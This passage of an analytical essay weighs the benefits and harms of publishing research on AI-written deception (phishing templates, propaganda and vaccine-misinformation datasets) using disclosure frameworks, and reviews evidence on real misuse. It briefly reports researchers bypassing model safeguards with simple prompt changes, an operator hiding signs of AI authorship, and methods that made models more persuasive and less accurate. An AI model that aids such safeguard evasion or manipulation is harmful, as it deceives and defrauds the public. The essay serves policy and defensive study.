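These results show that such data can help defenders, at least on the one test that Poliakov and Shvai used. But defenders may not need a public copy. Poliakov and Shvai did all the training on a laptop, and a team that can train a detector could presumably also pay GPT-5 to write its own 901 fallacies.

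*VaxGuard* (Ahmad, Lu and colleagues, 2025) released 30,000 false texts about vaccines to help people build detectors, but the need for them is harder to see. Five models wrote the texts in four roles, such as the fearmonger and the religious conspiracy theorist. GPT-3.5, already an old model, distinguished the false texts from accurate ones with 97% accuracy without being trained on them, which suggests that defenders have less need of 30,000 examples. The dataset may still be useful as a test, because all the models did worse on texts that Mistral had written.

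### Awareness

Authors who have no particular defender in mind tend to justify publishing by saying that it raises awareness. In their propaganda paper, Jose and colleagues write that highlighting the risks of language models can lead to more responsible deployments, but they do not say who would change their deployments or how. They also report that further training made one model much less willing to write propaganda, which is more useful to developers than general awareness of the risks.

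*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) justifies publication on the grounds that documenting the risks helps with monitoring and moderation. The paper studies Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write the posts. About 1% of the 673,127 posts it classified were political propaganda, and ten accounts had written 24% of that propaganda. Most of the comments on the propaganda posts were neither political nor propagandistic. The justification is quite convincing because the findings show moderators where to start, although it would be more convincing if Moltbook had acted on them.

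The Moltbook study generated no propaganda, but it warns that it could be informing malicious actors about the ability of language models to produce it. The warning is nearly identical to one in the earlier paper, which shares at least two authors with the study and did generate propaganda. Authors sometimes write an ethics statement because a conference or journal requires one, and repeated wording may be a sign that nobody reassessed the risk.

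The argument that publishing raises public awareness, even when it is a good one, supports publishing only the finding. The public can learn that models write propaganda on request without seeing the prompts. An author who wants to release prompts or a dataset needs another reason.

### Labels

Three of the teams rely partly on telling people how to use their data, though none explains who would check compliance. Ahmad and colleagues release theirs "strictly for non-commercial research purposes", Shen and colleagues promise to document the intended academic use, and Jose and colleagues intend their propaganda dataset for research and development only.

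The label on the vaccine dataset may keep out more people who want to detect misinformation than people who want to spread it. An anti-vaccine campaigner would ignore it, but a company building a commercial misinformation filter would probably respect it, since companies have lawyers and reputations to lose. Ahmad and colleagues also print the prompt they used, so a campaigner could produce new texts without the dataset.

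The restriction may have little to do with misuse. The authors mention it while discussing the licences of the models they used, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. But the authors also acknowledge that somebody could use the dataset to spread misinformation, and they respond only by emphasising that people should use it to improve detection.

Jose and colleagues go further by making people request their dataset, which at least allows for refusal. But they give no criteria for refusing, so it is hard to know how much protection this offers.

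### "Engineered Persuasion" and its template

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) make withholding a central part of their case in *Engineered Persuasion*. They studied how personal detail affects the credibility of a phishing email. They recruited 180 working Americans, who gave their name, employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. At the lowest level the model was given only the employer, and at the highest it was given all of these details. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

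The researchers collected 1,436 usable ratings. Average convincingness rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of responses that favoured opening the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The two middle levels had almost identical shares (36.4% and 36.3%), which were not clearly different from the lowest. The clearest increase came at the highest level, where the model also had information about the coworker and the project. When participants chose not to click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest.

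Detail could also backfire, and a third of the comments about personalisation were negative, usually because the email did not fit the person's work. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, which that person did not use. All of these figures describe what people said they would do in a survey about phishing, so they are not comparable with the click rates Czybik and colleagues measured in real inboxes.

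Francia and colleagues concede that attackers could use their findings. They write that, to reduce the risk, they emphasise lessons for defenders and do not release material that would make real attacks easier, such as participants' data, raw messages tied to real organisations and "prompts that are ready-to-use". They do provide the study's prompt with placeholders, citing transparency and reproducibility. An appendix contains the model's settings and the complete instructions to the model, with blanks for the target's details.

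Taken literally, the two statements are consistent. Nobody can get a usable email from the template without filling in the blanks, and the authors are open about what they have printed. But the blanks are little obstacle, because an attacker has to supply the target's details anyway, and in the study a script on the survey page filled them in automatically. A template is more useful to an attacker than a finished prompt, which would work on only one person.

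The distinction makes more sense as a way of protecting the participants. A finished prompt, the participants' data and the raw messages would all reveal where somebody works and with whom. Leaving them out is right for the people in the study, but it does little to protect the people a phisher might target later, even though the authors present it as a precaution against real attacks.

Printing the template probably did little harm, because a competent person could write something similar. In an earlier study by the same group, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) gave the same simple prompt to GPT-4 and to students working under time pressure. The 25 people who received the resulting text messages said they would click on 28% of the model's and 21% of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance.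 This suggests that an attacker can match a novice writer without a sophisticated prompt.

That study compared a model with people, though, so it does not show how much the template adds. A direct test would compare emails from the published template with emails from prompts that people who had not read the paper made up in ten minutes. If both sets were equally convincing, Francia and colleagues could defend the appendix by saying that it adds little, which would be a stronger defence than saying that the template is not ready to use.

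The authors also have a reasonable scientific motive for printing the template. The study compares four levels of detail, and readers need the wording to check that the levels differ only in the information the model received. The authors could have described the template in the paper and sent it to researchers on request, though they would then have had to answer the requests. Their main lesson for defenders, that personal details do not prove an email is genuine, doesn't depend on the template.

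### Reasons that conflict

Authors have to persuade reviewers that their work is new and important but does not help attackers. Ahmad and colleagues open their ethics statement by saying that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first study specifically of vaccine misinformation produced by language models. Liu and colleagues describe a gap in earlier research in their introduction and an existing trade in their ethics section.

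These claims can both be true if criminals already knew what the work reports as new to science, or if the work takes a new measurement of a known technique. It helps to ask what a deceiver would do differently after reading the paper. The propaganda experiment by Jose and colleagues would probably change a deceiver's behavior very little. The paper by Liu and colleagues would give a manipulator who had been posting on his own website good reason to post elsewhere, so their claim that the threat already exists needs more support than one purchase.

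A similar conflict arises when authors argue that a dataset was easy to make and that defenders need it, because if a propagandist can produce the same texts in an afternoon, so can someone building a detector. The argument still holds if the release includes something that only defenders value, such as expert annotations or a common test, but not if it contains only generated text.

Withholding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that attackers already know everything. If manipulators can buy the whole service for $14, publishing the templates of Liu and colleagues would hardly make manipulation easier. Most likely, the authors are not certain of their argument and have taken an easy precaution in case it is wrong. This is sensible, and they could give it as their reason.

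Authors who give the same reason for publishing can still make opposite decisions about what to release. Shen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both argue that defenders need their work, but Shen and colleagues put their misleading arguments on GitHub, while Liu and colleagues withheld their templates. Either decision might be right, but defenders' need can't justify one over the other until someone weighs it against the likely harm.

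## How can the benefits and harms of a paper be compared?

Weighing defenders' need for a paper against its likely harm means asking whether defenders and attackers would each learn something new, whether they could use it, and how much would change if they did. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) turned these questions into a framework for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote it after the debate over GPT-2, in which they thought researchers had borrowed arguments from computer security without checking whether those arguments applied to generated text.

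### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

The framework starts with counterfactual possession, the extent to which people would have the knowledge even without the publication. Attackers may work out a technique for themselves or learn it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A state propaganda agency may employ people who could have done the study, but many others who might misuse it have no such staff. Counterfactual possession also depends on what the researchers release, because far more people can write a program from a published description than would have had the idea.

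For a paper to do harm, attackers who lack the knowledge in it must also be able to use it. They have to come across the paper and understand it, and it has to contain enough of what they need. A good phishing email, for example, is no use without a list of addresses, a fake login page and some way of turning stolen passwords into money. Defensive knowledge can also do harm if attackers can adapt it, for example by using a guide to spotting fake reviews to write more convincing ones.

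Both factors also apply to defenders. A paper adds little to security if defenders would have found the result anyway, which is likely for a company like Facebook with many AI researchers.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people would work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Detecting generated text is a less reliable solution than it looks. The Grover team found that when they kept only the Grover articles that passed its own detector, the detector was worse at identifying these articles unless they retrained it on many of them. A forger with a free copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Solutions also differ in how easily they spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a defence that requires millions of people to read their email differently will spread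 slowly, if at all.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect these last two factors to make AI misuse hard to prevent, because it often exploits useful social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are harder to change than software. They tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it helps prevent it.

Most of the argument in ethics statements is about what attackers already know. Much less is about whether a defence exists or who would adopt it, even though a paper about an attack with no defence can help defenders only by warning them.

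### The Goldilocks zone

A paper makes no difference to people who are too unskilled to use it, or to people skilled enough to have found the result themselves. Those in between, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, nearly everyone who can apply it is in the zone. If a release is very easy to use, like a ready-made program for breaking into computers, the zone extends down to people with hardly any expertise.

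Different parts of a paper are most useful to different attackers. A new insight matters most to capable attackers who had nearly found it themselves. Code matters most to less capable attackers, since a good programmer could rebuild it from the paper's description. Model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model.

Since 2020, chatbots have probably lowered both the skill needed to use a paper on generating deceptive text and the skill needed to do without it. Somebody who can't program can now paste in a published prompt, but can also ask the chatbot to write one. The people who gain most from a published prompt today may be those who can use a chatbot well but would not have thought of the particular trick.

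### A worked example

Shevlane and Dafoe offer no formula, but most of their factors combine naturally by multiplication. A paper does no extra harm through a fraudster who already has the method, and none through one who can't apply it. A simple version is:

Harm = number of attackers × share who lack the method × share of those who could apply it × extra harm each would do

Defensive gain = current losses × share of losses the defence prevents × share of defenders who adopt it × share of those who would not have found it anyway

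Net value = defensive gain − harm + other benefits

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately limit their framework to security, but they list other benefits of publishing, including scientific progress, economic growth, better oversight of research spending and more public control over science. For a study of deceptive text, the main benefit of this kind is probably that other researchers can check the result and build on it. A paper that slightly worsens security might still be worth publishing for these reasons.

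Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper describes a new way of writing phishing emails. Of 1,000 fraudsters, 90% already have the method. Of the other 100, 20% could apply it after reading the paper. Each of these 20 people would do $10,000 of extra harm in a year, for a total of $200,000.

The defenders lose $5 million a year to phishing. The paper suggests a defence that cuts losses by 10%, 30% of defenders adopt it, and half of those would not have found it otherwise. The defensive gain is $75,000, so publishing everything causes a net loss of $125,000.

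Suppose instead that the paper includes the finding and the defence but omits the prompts. Only 5 of the 100 fraudsters can then apply the method, which reduces the harm to $50,000. Defenders lose 20% of their gain because some of them needed the prompts for testing, which leaves $60,000. The net effect is now a benefit of $10,000. The table also shows what happens if 98% of fraudsters already have the method.

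| Fraudsters who already have the method | Release | Harm | Defensive gain | Net effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Everything | $200,000 | $75,000 | −$125,000 |
| 90% | Prompts withheld | $50,000 | $60,000 | +$10,000 |
| 98% | Everything | $40,000 | $75,000 | +$35,000 |
| 98% | Prompts withheld | $10,000 | $60,000 | +$50,000 |

An author could truthfully write "most attackers already know this" whether 90% or 98% of fraudsters know the method, but the number who could learn something is 100 at 90% and only 20 at 98%. With these numbers, full release improves security only if more than 96.25% of fraudsters already have the method, and it is better than withholding the prompts only if more than 99% do.

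The other benefits could change the decision. At 90%, publishing the prompts would be right if their value to science exceeded the $135,000 gap between the two releases. At 98%, the gap would be only $15,000. Arguing for transparency this way is more useful than simply mentioning it, because the author has to estimate how much the prompts are worth to other researchers.

It's easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The extra harm is the harm a fraudster does beyond what he would have done with his old method, not his whole income from fraud. The fraudsters who "already have the method" should include only those who know that it works and would use it, not everybody who could have invented it, because a paper can draw their attention to it (Bostrom's "attention hazard"). The terms also depend on each other. Fraudsters who still lack a widely known method are probably less skilled than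 average, so fewer of them could apply it. And if 98% of fraudsters have the method rather than 90%, current losses are probably higher, which makes a defence more valuable.

Published studies provide data for only some of the terms. The click rates that Czybik and colleagues measured help to estimate the extra harm per attacker, but not how many attackers there are or what they know.

### Publishing before somebody else does

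Some authors argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside when deciding whether to publish, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The argument that a paper does no harm because others will publish the same findings can fail when several teams rely on it. Suppose five teams discover the same phishing method in the same year. Each can say that its own paper makes no difference because four others are coming. If all five publish for that reason, they cause harm that they could have prevented by all holding back.

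However, the reply is much less convincing if the other teams won't follow the rule. If four teams are certain to publish everything next month, the fifth prevents very little by holding back. GPT-2 provides some evidence for each side. Several groups kept their replications private, but many people were deciding separately, and one public release was enough to undo the effect of their restraint.

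The argument has another problem, even if no other team would cooperate. If another team will publish in three months, holding back delays the harm by three months, but publishing now also brings the defensive gain forward by only three months. In the example where 90% of fraudsters have the method, a year of full release has a net cost of $125,000, so three months cost about $31,000 if the effects accrue evenly. A rival's plan to publish makes the net loss smaller, but can't by itself turn a harmful release into a useful one. It doesn't reduce the credit for publishing first, which may explain some of the argument's appeal to authors.

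If another team is about to publish similar work, that could change whether a paper's benefits outweigh its harms, but only if the two papers would differ. For example, if the other team plans to publish prompts for generating deceptive text without a defence, it is valuable to publish a defence first, though this doesn't justify publishing the prompts too.

Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This seems too strict, because a rule about future papers can't remove what attackers have already read, and counting that knowledge again would exaggerate a new paper's harm. They do have a point that small steps can add up, as in GPT-2's staged release.

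Their advice to judge a line of research, and not just a single paper, is a better safeguard. For example, GPT-2's text was hard to steer, but Grover and CTRL had begun to solve that problem before the end of 2019. Authors can consider both what attackers already have and what the next two or three papers are likely to add.

### Other models of disclosure

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Swire, a legal scholar, wanted to know why security experts repeat opposite slogans. Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", but a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". Openness is clearly right when a disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as advocates of open-source software assume it does. Secrecy is right when a disclosure helps attackers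 a lot and defenders little, which is common in war. When a disclosure helps neither side much, the information is in effect already in the public domain. When it helps both sides a lot, Swire calls it "information sharing".

Many papers on deceptive text probably belong in that last group, where knowing that both effects are high doesn't tell an author which is higher. The security specialist Adam Shostack admired the model but noted that it rates effects only as high or low, without numbers. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) also argued that estimating how much attackers learn from each attack is harder than Swire had allowed, and that underestimating it leads to bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard. Shostack added that nobody knows how well the underground market in information works. The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge from one $14 purchase whether manipulators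 of AI search already know what a paper would tell them.

An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains why secrecy works better for armies than for software. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but later ones will have heard about it. Attackers can probe software easily and repeatedly, so they soon find its hidden defenses. Spam filters have the same weakness, because a fraudster can keep sending variants until one gets through. In a phishing email, though, the fraudster is the one hiding a trap, and publishing the trick protects only the readers who learn about it.

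Anderson (2002), in *Security in open versus closed systems*, argued that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. If that is the default, anyone who says that openness favours one side should be able to explain why. In deceptive-text research this is sometimes easy. Expert annotations of propaganda mostly help people who build detectors, while a template for phishing emails is more directly useful to people who send them.

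*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) models the problem as a game between a government and terrorists. It distinguishes general information, which either side can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows about. Releasing general information speeds up both sides' search, so it is worthwhile when the government is sufficiently better at finding and fixing weaknesses. In one example, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could get past American border checks by degrading his fingerprints. Taking more fingerprints from people with poor prints would largely solve the problem, and the border programme was adopting a version of this.

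Releasing target-specific information makes an attack more likely but less likely to succeed. Shapiro and Siegel find that the government should release it if the chance that terrorists already know it exceeds some threshold, and that this threshold is lower when defenders gain more from the release. In the phishing example, the threshold for full release would likewise fall from 96.25% to 92.5% if 60% of defenders adopted the defence instead of 30%.

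Their model also accounts for something the simple formula omits, which is that protecting one target can divert attackers to another. If a paper helps banks block phishing emails, some fraudsters may start texting pensioners instead, and a calculation that includes only the banks' savings will overstate the paper's net benefit.

Shapiro and Siegel favour openness more often than Shevlane and Dafoe do, largely because they think a society has far more analysts than a terrorist group. Society may have this advantage in detecting propaganda, which universities and large platforms both study. The advantage seems smaller for fraud, since a fraudster can use a phishing template without analysing anything, and most of his targets will never read a paper about phishing.

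### Marginal risk

In the debate over AI models with public weights, people often compare risks by looking at marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the additional risk to society from open models compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. They recommend six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
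2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. A study of phishing described the threat clearly but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not show whether the propaganda works or what it costs to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues think that running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs much more than writing the posts. If so, a paper that makes the writing even cheaper adds little harm, even if its method works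 well.

The same steps would improve many ethics statements, even for papers that release no model, because authors would have to say what they are comparing their paper with. A phishing prompt looks dangerous compared with a world without chatbots, but nearly harmless if any chatbot will write the email. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones. It seems sensible to consider at least what attackers can do now and what they could do if similar papers had also withheld material. The second baseline shows the cumulative effect of small steps, which worries Shevlane and Dafoe.

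A lack of evidence for marginal risk does not show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues say that the incomplete studies may be correct but insufficient to show an increase in risk. They also acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. The method is best seen as a careful way to estimate the harm in the formula.

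### Deciding without good numbers

Shapiro and Siegel call some of these trade-offs "inherently unknowable", such as the future value of a scientific result if it is public compared with its value if it is secret. Errors also multiply, so an author who overestimates each of the four terms for harm by a factor of two gets a result that is 16 times too high.

Some of the benefits and harms can in principle be measured. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further. Someone could test for a similar effect with deceptive text by checking whether a technique becomes more common in real phishing emails after a paper describes it.

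Until then, it is often enough to know which values would change the decision. In the invented example, withholding the prompts is the best of the three options for security if between 88% and 99% of fraudsters already have the method. Below 88%, publishing nothing would be better, and above 99%, publishing everything would be. Authors who are confident that the share is between those two values don't need a precise estimate.

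Fraud is relatively easy to weigh because its losses are in money. There is no agreed price for a parent's false belief about a vaccine or for an election in which voters can't tell who is speaking. Listing such harms separately is probably better than inventing a dollar figure that makes the total look complete.

Even a correct total doesn't show who gains and who loses. When the authors withhold the prompts and 90% of fraudsters have the method, defenders save $60,000 and victims lose $50,000. If the savings go to companies with security departments and the losses to people without one, the victims bear a loss they didn't agree to and get none of the benefit. One response is to give their losses more weight. Counting each dollar they lose as $1.50 turns the net gain of $10,000 into a net loss of $15,000. Another is to publish only with something that helps the people most exposed, such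 as a warning they will see.

The people who decide also have their own interests. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists later targeted. The risk of backlash gives officials a reason to keep too much secret. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because they get credit for publishing and will probably never hear from anyone who loses money to a fraudster using their paper.

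Some people would therefore replace the calculation with a precautionary rule. A strict version is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. If the worst plausible case is that 90% of fraudsters already have the method, an author following this rule would publish without the prompts, which still has a net security benefit of $10,000. If the figure is 80%, the same release does $40,000 of net harm, so the author would publish nothing. The decision then depends on how low a percentage the author considers plausible.

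Withholding a paper also has a worst case. The $5 million of annual losses continues whether or not the paper is published, and if the defence prevented half of those losses instead of a tenth, withholding even the partial version would cost defenders $300,000 a year. A rule based only on the dangers of publishing would leave out this loss. Strict precaution makes more sense when publishing could cause a catastrophe, which is not true of most phishing and fake-review studies. Research on influence operations is harder to classify.

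A more moderate precaution is to delay publishing the prompts, since authors can release them later but can't take them back. Suppose the prompts are worth $40,000 to other researchers, and the authors don't know whether 90% or 98% of fraudsters have the method. If it is 90%, they should withhold the prompts, and if it is 98%, they should publish them. They can publish everything else first, then add the prompts if it becomes clear that nearly every fraudster has the method. Researchers go without the prompts in the meantime, so waiting is only worthwhile if somebody is going to look for the evidence.

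## Does publication help people who want to deceive?

Nobody appears to have documented a fraud or propaganda campaign whose organisers took their method from a paper, which would be the clearest evidence that publication helps deceivers. There is good evidence that deceivers use AI and that AI-written text can deceive people, but publication may have had little to do with either.

### What deceivers use

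AI companies publish threat reports about customers they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also from OpenAI, describe three more. Of these ten, seven were influence operations, two were scams, and one looked like an attempt from China to recruit American officials and analysts. OpenAI does not trace any of them to published research.

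OpenAI rates most of the influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6.

| Influence operation | What the operators used AI for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | ChatGPT wrote and translated posts for many accounts | Top of category 3 |
| "No Bell", probably Russian | ChatGPT wrote articles that African news sites ran under an invented academic's name | Low category 4 |
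| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | ChatGPT wrote news stories and comments on them | Low category 4, though typical posts got fewer than ten reactions |
| "Cyber special operations" by Chinese law enforcement | Locally run open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, by the user's account; ChatGPT edited status reports | By the user's count, under 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms got more than 300 shares or comments |
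| Two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy | ChatGPT wrote comments and drew cartoons | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a think tank promoted from Russia | ChatGPT wrote posts advertising its website | Low category 3 |

Most of the writing tasks were simple. Scammers who posed as law firms mainly asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. The "No Bell" propagandist sometimes asked for text without em dashes so readers would be less likely to suspect AI. ChatGPT refused to help plan a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, but a later status report suggests the campaign went ahead without its help.

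One batch of posts shows that audience size limited these operations. A "Fish Food" operator had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X each published one. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, the most of the six, while an account with 827 followers got 57, the fewest. Better wording would hardly close that gap, so a paper that helps propagandists write more convincingly may leave their main problem, reaching people, unsolved. The operators of a Cambodian romance scam found their audience by buying advertisements aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. Their messages to ChatGPT suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

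Some operators do their own research. In one of the campaigns about American technology policy, they uploaded a report on how to use Facebook's groups, advertising and recommendations to gain reach, and how to avoid detection. The people behind the Burke Institute used academic work, but only for show. OpenAI found that they had copied 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website and credited some to the wrong scholars.

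Other companies also report that deceivers regularly use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations and scams among the misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company had earlier caught someone using its Claude models to run an "influence-as-a-service" operation, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers were using AI to research and deceive their targets more efficiently. By May 2026 the group was describing "industrial-scale" use.

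Independent researchers also find that efficiency is a large part of AI's appeal to propagandists. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make or counter propaganda, and concluded that saving effort mattered more than making deceptive deepfakes. An investigator at the disinformation detection firm Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. But uptake is uneven. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, compared six countries, including Hungary, India and Nigeria, and criticised other scholars for often assuming that AI will transform propaganda everywhere.

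In all these cases the benefit seems to come from the models themselves. OpenAI does not report that any of the ten groups had trained its own model to persuade people, which is the kind of technique a paper would help with most.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared a campaign before and after it began using AI. They studied DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet. At first its operators copied articles, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the name of the source. From 20 September 2023 they used a language model to rewrite articles instead. The researchers could date the switch because the text no longer matched its sources word for word, and because one article from the first day contained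 a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

The team analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. Comparing with the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, would have exaggerated the effect. The articles also covered a wider range of topics after the switch.

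Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before it switched to AI and ten from afterward. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

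AI seems to have helped the operators publish more articles, but not more convincing ones. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time. They also think most of the articles were there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The site's main purpose was to spread invented stories, such as one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media.

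The operators accidentally left parts of their instructions in the published articles. One set specified a cynical tone about the American government and NATO, and another specified a slant towards Republicans. Anybody could have written these instructions without reading a research paper.

### What a paper could add to a chatbot

Deceivers can already ask a chatbot to write for them, so a published method helps them only if it works better than a plain request. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured this difference in three experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

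Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques from the research literature, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The best prompt would therefore gain a propagandist about two points, and one sentence in a newspaper would be enough to explain it.

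Further training (post-training) made models up to 51% more persuasive. In the most effective method, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which replies would persuade, using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how people's opinions changed. At each turn, the model in the conversation drafted at least 12 replies, and the trained GPT-4o picked one. With this help, a small Llama model moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6, making it at least as persuasive as an ordinary GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

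In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models could become "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The results support this, but a massive proprietary system was choosing the small model's words. A propagandist avoiding OpenAI's monitoring would have to train a substitute for that system on another model, which the experiments did not test. They would also need thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after. This data is expensive to collect, so releasing it would help a propagandist far more than releasing the prompts.

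The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. But the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

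All these effects depend on people being willing to talk to a chatbot. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would argue about politics with one for that long outside a paid study. A 200-word message from the same models was clearly less persuasive than a conversation.

Phishing experiments have the advantage of measuring what people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) first reported the test on 101 people that later appeared in a journal. Czybik and colleagues' study of university staff was much larger.

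| Study | Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted from existing spam | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by human experts | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Tailored by AI | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Tailored by AI with human help | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
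| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by a person | 24.2% |

The tie between AI and human experts in the smaller study is less impressive than it looks. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could easily be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

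Heiding and colleagues used ordinary commercial models without extra training and bypassed their safeguards with simple changes to the prompts. In an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT emails had a click rate of 30% to 44%, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using rules for making a message credible. The two experiments are not closely comparable, but they suggest that AI phishing improved a good deal in about a year. At least some of this improvement probably came from better models, which phishers get whether or not anybody publishes a paper on phishing.

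The larger study gives a better idea of what a published method could add. Generic AI emails did no better than generic human ones, so fluent writing alone gave no advantage. Tailoring helped, but probably less than the click rates of 10.0% for tailored emails and about 4% for generic ones suggest. The software could tailor emails only to people with information about them online. Most recipients of the generic emails had no such information, and these people tended to click less whatever they received. Among people who did have information online, the click rate for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and how much information there was. These subgroups had only about 100 people each, but they suggest that tailoring increased clicks by a factor of one and a half to two.

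A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did much better than the software, but needed almost 12 hours for 100 emails. The published method's advantage for a phisher is therefore scale. Reproducing it also takes more work than writing a prompt, because the team had to combine several models and train some of them on sample emails to get well-structured messages. The study did not test whether the emails would get past a spam filter, since the university had set its filter to let them through.

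Some findings can help phishers even if they don't build anything. In a small study of text messages, Francia and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they would click on a message about their job than on one about their hobbies or social media posts.

### Why misuse is hard to trace to a paper

These experiments show how AI text can affect readers. To show that publication increased deception, someone would have to find a deceiver who got a method from a paper and would not otherwise have had it.

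Deceivers hide what they do, so investigators depend on company records and on mistakes such as the notes in DC Weekly's articles. A group that runs open-weight models on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. Czybik and colleagues assumed that their hypothetical attacker would run models this way for secrecy. Investigators in the United States have also lost some help. Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

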